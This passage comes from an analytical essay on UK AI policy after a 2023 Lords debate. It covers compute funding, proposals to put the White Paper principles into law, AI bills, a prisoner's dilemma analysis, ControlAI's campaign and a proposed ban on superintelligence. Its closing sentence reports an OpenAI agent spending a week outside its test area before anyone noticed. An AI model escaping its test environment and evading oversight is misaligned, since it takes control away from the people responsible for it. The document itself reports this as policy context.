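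EPCC's director, Mark Parsons, wrote there that it was "disappointing that the UK has not moved more quickly". He was baffled that the national research funder had decided to close the previous machine, ARCHER2, more than a year before its replacement would arrive. Nobody will know the new computer's exact speed until the competition between suppliers ends. The computer will have 24 megawatts of electricity, about as much as 14 Edinburgh Airports use but a fiftieth of the 1.2 gigawatts planned for OpenAI's data centre site in Abilene, Texas.

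The government has added to this since. In June 2025 DSIT (2025), the science and technology department, promised to expand the AI Research Resource at least twentyfold by 2030. A year later the UK government announced another £750 million for a "new national AI supercomputer", including £400 million for chips. This appears to be a separate machine from Edinburgh's, although the price is the same. Ministers have gone some way towards providing the computing power Ravensdale wanted, but more slowly than originally planned.

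### Putting the five principles into law

Ravensdale thought the 2023 White Paper "a pretty sensible approach", but as a minimum he wanted its five principles on a statutory footing soon. In summary, they were:

- safety, security and robustness, so that AI systems work reliably and the people responsible for them keep checking for risks
- appropriate transparency and explainability, so that people can find out when an organisation is using AI and get some account of how it reaches decisions
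- fairness, so that AI does not discriminate unlawfully or undermine anyone's legal rights
- accountability and governance, so that identifiable people answer for what a system does
- contestability and redress, so that people can challenge a harmful decision and have it put right

Under the White Paper, ministers could only ask regulators to apply these principles. A regulator takes its powers and duties from Acts of Parliament, so if a principle conflicted with its legal remit, it had to follow the remit. A statutory duty to have due regard to the principles would require regulators to consider them properly. Someone harmed by a decision that ignored them could then ask a court to review it. The White Paper expected the government to introduce such a duty after a trial period, so Ravensdale was asking ministers to do sooner what they already had in mind.

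The duty would bind regulators, not the companies that build AI, and it would not give regulators any new powers. Ravensdale said that a statutory footing would provide "enhanced powers", but a power to demand documents, inspect a laboratory or withdraw a product has to be written into law separately. He did not say which of these he wanted.

A bigger problem is that this proposal does not fully address the danger he began with, superintelligence. The principles suit particular fields, such as medicine, finance and broadcasting, well enough, and would help someone whom a bank's software had unfairly refused a loan. But no regulator was responsible for a powerful general-purpose model while a company was still training it. Even with all five principles in law, a company could have built a superintelligence without any existing regulator having a clear right to intervene.

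Some peers thought ministers should not change the law. Lord Udny-Lister, a Conservative, said the government had the balance right and must never copy the "prescriptive and restrictive approach" of the European Union. Lord Browne of Ladyton, a Labour former defence secretary, thought clear signals of coming regulation would give businesses more confidence to plan. Browne's argument is strongest if companies already expect some kind of law, as many did in 2023. Camrose did not say whether he would put the principles into law. He called the White Paper a first step and said ministers were "unafraid to take further steps if needed".

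### The government AI bill

Ravensdale described his proposals as "the bones of an AI Bill", which would set up the research body, give regulators their initial powers and provide the funding. He said he hoped to see a bill, or at least some concrete steps, in that autumn's King's Speech, in which the monarch reads out the government's plans for new laws. The speech, given in November 2023, contained no AI bill.

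In March 2024 Lord Holmes, a backbencher, moved the second reading of his own bill, telling peers that it was "time to legislate and to lead", as Hansard's *Second Reading* (2024) records. The bill would have created an AI authority and written the five principles into law, which brought it closer to Ravensdale's minimum than any government measure. The Lords passed it, but it lapsed when Parliament dissolved for the general election that summer.

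After winning the election, Labour promised a tougher approach. In the King's Speech of July 2024, the government undertook to seek legislation placing "requirements on those working to develop the most powerful artificial intelligence models" (quoted in BusinessCloud). The requirements were aimed at the companies themselves, to address a gap left by the five principles. No bill followed, and the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) found AI legislation "conspicuous in its absence" from the latest King's Speech, in May 2026. That speech did include a Regulating for Growth Bill, which would let businesses test new products, including AI, under controlled conditions.

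The promise still seemed to stand in June 2026, when the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, referred to AI legislation due that autumn, according to Nation.Cymru's *UK to put £750m towards supercomputer to lead the way in AI technology*. It is not clear which bill she meant. In October came an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already going through the Lords. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* described it as a way for the government to learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats. Elle Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, read it as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If Smith is right, the amendment could matter a good deal, but it would still be part of a cyber security law.

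In November 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that Britain had no legislative framework for the safety of the most advanced AI. The AI Security Institute depended on companies' voluntary cooperation, so there was no guarantee that it would see a model before release or that anyone would act if it disagreed with the company about safety. The committee listed ten gaps, including the lack of any legal power to access models or halt their deployment.

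Narayan had made Ravensdale's point about understanding in a speech on 12 October. Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, recalled that early laws to protect children in factories had achieved little because the state could not enforce them, until it created an inspectorate of four in 1833. The example is good, but it also counts against the government's position, because the factory inspectors drew their powers from an Act of Parliament, while the AI Security Institute has expertise but no comparable powers.

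On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that Britain should not pass its own law regulating the most advanced AI. The main reason, Ana Maria Constantin (2026) reported in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*, was that companies might respond by withholding their best models from Britain. Officials also feared that the Institute could lose its early access to American systems if Britain created a new regulator. Ministers now worried that regulation would stop the research that Ravensdale had expected to make regulation possible.

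Reynolds's worry has some basis. Viscount Chandos had pointed out in the 2023 debate that the EU's data protection rules became a worldwide standard because of the size of its market, an advantage that Britain lacks. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the business committee, replied to Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. The strength of Reynolds's objection depends on what a law would require. A company might delay a British launch to avoid compulsory testing before release, which Reynolds specifically rejected. It would have little reason to delay just because regulators had to take account of five principles, the minimum that Ravensdale asked for. The objection is therefore a much better argument against Labour's 2024 promise than against Ravensdale's minimum.

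## International agreement and the campaign for binding rules

In his closing speech of July 2023, Ravensdale addressed the problem that one country's rules do not bind others, which Reynolds would also raise three years later. He endorsed Lord Rees's call for an enforceable regulatory system with "global range". He also cited a remark by Lord Watson of Wyre Forest, a former deputy leader of the Labour Party, that nations were in a prisoner's dilemma over AI. Ravensdale asked how they could break it down and find common interests, and answered with a line from an anti-nuclear manifesto of 1955. The transcript in Parallel Parliament shows that he did not propose a treaty, a pause or a new international body, and that he offered his son's advice to stop inventing AI as an anecdote rather than a policy.

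### The prisoner's dilemma

The name comes from a story about two prisoners whom the police question separately. Each does better by informing on the other, but if both inform, both serve longer than if both had kept quiet. The table applies this to two states developing AI, using invented scores in which higher is better.

| | State B holds back | State B races |
|---|---|---|
| **State A holds back** | A scores 3, B scores 3 | A scores 1, B scores 4 |
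| **State A races** | A scores 4, B scores 1 | A scores 2, B scores 2 |

If B holds back, A scores 3 by holding back and 4 by racing. If B races, A scores 1 by holding back and 2 by racing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both race and score 2 each, when they could have scored 3 each by holding back. A promise to hold back does not help, because each would gain by breaking it.

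Repeated dealings can change this. Suppose the states collect these scores every year, and each holds back only as long as it sees the other doing so. A state that cheats gains one point in the first year and loses one in every later year. On average, cheating leaves it worse off if the chance of their dealings continuing for another year is always above 50%. Verification matters because it limits how long cheating goes unnoticed. If discovery takes three years instead of one, that chance must be above 79% for cheating to leave the state worse off.

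Superintelligence could upset this calculation, because the first state to build it might gain a lead that nobody could reverse, and other states could not punish it in later years. But if the danger is as serious as Ravensdale feared, the scores in the table are wrong, because a state gains nothing by building something it cannot control. If racing alone is worth less than 3, neither state gains by cheating on a partner that is holding back, and each needs only to be confident that the other will hold back too.

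Watson seems to have had this second situation in mind. According to Parallel Parliament, he said that whatever Britain's disagreements with China, Russia or Iran, "humanity's interests align" in the face of uncontrolled AI. Strictly speaking, that is not a prisoner's dilemma, and it is more hopeful. But it depends on governments believing in the danger, and Rough (2026) reported in the House of Commons Library briefing *AI safety* that there was still disagreement about what the risks are and how likely they are. Lord Skidelsky was gloomier, and thought no state had any incentive to stop funding AI that promised it a military advantage.

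### The Russell–Einstein Manifesto

The philosopher Bertrand Russell, himself a hereditary peer, launched the Manifesto in London on 9 July 1955. Albert Einstein had signed it that April, days before he died. The 11 signatories, nearly all of them scientists, warned that a war fought with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. They asked scientists to meet and assess the danger. They also urged governments to admit publicly that a world war could not serve their purposes, and to settle their disputes peacefully. Ravensdale quoted its best-known line, "Remember your humanity, and forget the rest".

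The line states a common interest but does not show how to enforce anything. The signatories thought an agreement to give up nuclear weapons would help by reducing tension, but they expected both sides to start making the bombs again as soon as a war broke out. Their real aim was to abolish war, which is much more ambitious than the regulatory system Rees wanted.

Ravensdale gave the Manifesto too much credit when he said it had brought scientists and policymakers together to solve the problem. No serving minister signed it, and the meetings began two years later, when 22 scientists from ten countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, met in the Canadian village of Pugwash. The Pugwash conferences gave scientists from both sides of the Cold War an informal way to talk, and some of these scientists advised their governments.

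Their work on nuclear testing shows the uses and limits of such talks. In 1962, American and Soviet scientists at a Pugwash meeting suggested using sealed, automatic seismic stations to detect underground explosions. Their governments discussed the idea but could not agree on the number of inspections. The Soviet Union offered up to three a year, while the United States wanted at least seven. The 1963 treaty therefore banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance, but allowed underground testing to continue. The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968.

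The Cuban missile crisis and public fear of radioactive fallout probably did more than Pugwash to bring about the test ban. The ban came eight years after the Manifesto, and a similar delay after the AI extinction statement of May 2023 would put the first treaty limiting advanced AI in 2031. The treaties did not end the arms race either, as the world's stock of nuclear warheads grew from under 3,000 in 1955 to about 70,000 in 1986.

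The comparison with AI is strongest in who gave the warning. In both cases, some of the scientists who had made the technology possible said it endangered everyone, including the country that got it first. But the 1955 warning came after Hiroshima, whereas nobody has yet seen a superintelligence. Governments also owned the bombs, while private companies build AI and sell it to millions of willing customers.

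Verification also differs from the nuclear case. Lord Markham, a Conservative, told the Lords in January 2026 that nuclear weapons need huge, visible infrastructure and North Korea acquired them anyway, while superintelligence would take fewer resources and be easier to hide. He is only partly right. Al-Qaeda, one of his examples, could hardly build a data centre on the scale of OpenAI's Abilene site in secret. Inspectors could count its chips, though they would find it harder to tell what the chips were computing, and a thief could copy a finished model. An agreement would therefore be easier to check before a large training run than after it.

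Ravensdale's nuclear comparison was entirely about weapons and diplomacy. Despite his job, he did not use either speech to recommend the rules for nuclear reactors, under which an operator has to satisfy a safety regulator before starting one up. Lord Harries mentioned the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear sites for signs of weapons work, as a possible model for an AI regulator.

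### The statement he signed

ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* lists "The Lord Ravensdale" among its supporters. The statement says that Nobel prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have called for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. It says that specialised AI, such as systems for science and medicine, has benefits, but warns that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". It asks Britain to keep its promise of binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems, a reference to Labour's 2024 pledge.

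This goes further than the minimum he sought in 2023, which was to put the five principles into law, because it would bind the companies themselves. "Would compromise" is also firmer than his earlier references to tail risks. However, other people wrote the text, and he does not appear to have explained publicly why he signed it.

ControlAI does not say when he signed, but it began briefing British politicians in November 2024, so he must have signed more than a year after the debate. He is about a quarter of the way down the list, which is not alphabetical. He may have signed fairly early, but ControlAI does not explain the order. The list also includes Browne, Fairfax and Clement-Jones, who all spoke in his debate, and Viscount Camrose, who, as minister, had defended the White Paper against him.

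The statement does not mention a ban on developing superintelligence. ControlAI calls for one separately, and the two are easily confused. In January 2026, Clement-Jones told the Lords that more than 100 parliamentarians backed ControlAI's campaign, then listed its proposals, which included a ban on deliberately developing superintelligence and a licensing system for advanced AI. He described ControlAI's programme fairly, but the statement the parliamentarians had signed was narrower. Someone who wanted compulsory safety tests but opposed a ban could consistently sign it.

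Ravensdale may have signed other open letters on AI, but there is no evidence that he has. In September 2026 more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in support of a ban on superintelligence. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, named several signatories, including the former head of the civil service Lord Butler, but not Ravensdale. This is weak evidence that he did not sign, because the article omitted most of the names.

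### The case for and against a moratorium

The Lords held two debates on superintelligence in January 2026. Fairfax secured the first. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer and another of ControlAI's signatories, opened the second by asking what plans ministers had to propose an international moratorium. Ravensdale did not speak in that debate. Peers disagreed less about the danger than about whether a moratorium could work (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

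Hunt argued that countries had reached agreements in worse times. He pointed to nuclear arms control in the 1980s and to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which more than 98% of countries have ratified. Clement-Jones added the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, and said that every country had signed it within two years. But about two dozen countries signed at first, and the last ratifications came in 2009. The protocol is still an encouraging case, though manufacturers could develop substitutes for the chemicals it banned. Specialised AI might be a similar substitute if it provides enough of what governments and companies want from superintelligence.

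The history of weapons treaties also supports what the table suggests about verification. The Chemical Weapons Convention has its own inspectors, but the Biological Weapons Convention has none, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its germ weapons programme after signing it in 1972.

Hunt answered the complaint that it is too early to act by citing Baroness Warnock's committee on fertility treatment, which proposed a 14-day limit on embryo research when scientists could keep embryos alive for only two days. Britain gained from settling the question early. This is a good precedent for national rules but a weaker one for a moratorium, since no country expected embryo research to give it military superiority.

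Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative, thought a moratorium "highly desirable" but impossible in the short term, because Donald Trump's administration would not regulate AI and would probably obstruct others. Tarassenko, after talking to colleagues at the AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, concluded that a moratorium could not be enforced. He preferred an ethics commission and a consultation on compelling companies to open their models for safety testing. Lord Patel, one of the crossbenchers Ravensdale had credited with suggesting the 2023 debate, also thought moratoriums would not work.

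Markham mainly feared that the West would stop while North Korea carried on. That is a strong objection to a one-sided moratorium, but Hunt had asked about an international one. Hunt and others cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said he would support a pause if every other company and country joined it. A player in a prisoner's dilemma might well say the same, and the statement doesn't commit Hassabis to anything until the others join.

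Baroness Lloyd of Effra, replying for the government, did not take up the moratorium. She said existing regulators should oversee most AI at the point of use. Clement-Jones had already objected that nobody can regulate the use of a system they have lost the ability to control. Lloyd also said the AI Security Institute was now coordinating a network of ten countries working on how to evaluate advanced AI. She did not present this as preparation for a treaty, but treaty inspectors would need shared methods of measurement.

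### Sobel's bill

On 8 September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, using a procedure that lets a backbencher make a short speech in favour of a new law. ControlAI drew up the bill. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a draft that may differ from Sobel's final text, defines superintelligence as any AI system that could seriously damage national security because it can neutralise or get round the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police.

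This is a less demanding test than Ravensdale's "in every area", but nobody could safely check whether a system met it. The draft therefore also restricts what it calls precursors, which include computing power, skills such as hacking and manipulating people, and the use of AI to automate AI research.

Under the bill, individuals could face life imprisonment, and companies a fine of £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The same maximum penalties apply to automating AI research. An engineer who deliberately let AI agents plan and run their own experiments, without human approval at each important stage, could in principle go to prison for life without having built anything close to a superintelligence. A company whose new model was markedly better at hacking would also face a legal presumption that its work carried a substantial risk. Ravensdale had wanted research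 to give Britain a competitive advantage, and a bill this broad would be hard to reconcile with that aim.

The bill would also require ministers to seek an international ban, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. The letter to Burnham asked the government to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to pursue one. In the terms of the table, Britain would hold back first and then try to persuade the others. Britain would give up less by holding back than either of the two leading countries in the race would, but its example would also give them less reason to follow.

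The government refused to support the bill. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that ministers were considering narrower measures on national security. The second reading was due on Friday 13 November, but its outcome is unclear. Bills of this kind usually wait behind others on a Friday, and a single MP can block one that the House has no time to debate. The bill had not become law by early December, and Pinsent Masons noted that private members' bills very rarely do.

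### What the campaign has achieved

By 5 May 2026, 125 politicians had signed ControlAI's statement, 93 of them at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures. The figures come from *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, in which lgonza compares the campaign with eight others in Britain. About three staff did most of the work, holding more than 160 meetings over 16 months, and nearly half the politicians they met who did not already support the campaign went on to sign. Zero Hour, a climate campaign, took about five and a half years to win over 246 politicians. Members of a group that works closely with ControlAI wrote the comparison and disclosed the connection, so their high rating of the campaign is to be expected.

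The 93 signatories are about 6% of all MPs and peers, and signing a statement is far from changing the law. Friends of the Earth collected 412 MPs' signatures for the climate campaign that helped produce the Climate Change Act 2008. ControlAI also has far less access to ministers than the industry does. Between late 2024 and the end of 2025, lgonza counted at least 530 ministerial meetings on AI with companies and their allies, and about one with ControlAI.

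The campaign has put superintelligence on Parliament's agenda. Ben Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP who signed the statement, secured a debate that Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, described as the first in the Commons on the subject. The date is uncertain because Mansfield (2026), in *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*, expected it on the evening of 26 October, but Davies was still describing it as upcoming on 18 November.

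It has had less success with legislation. In March 2026 Sobel and 11 other MPs proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, written with ControlAI's help, that would have let ministers shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. The government rejected the idea in September because blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if it remained available elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which relayed a BBC report.

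Sobel's version would also have required a report on the causes of AI emergencies. This requirement overlaps with the government's own October amendment, so the campaign may have had some influence. But ministers had other reasons to act by then. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that an OpenAI agent had spent a week outside its test area before the company noticed.
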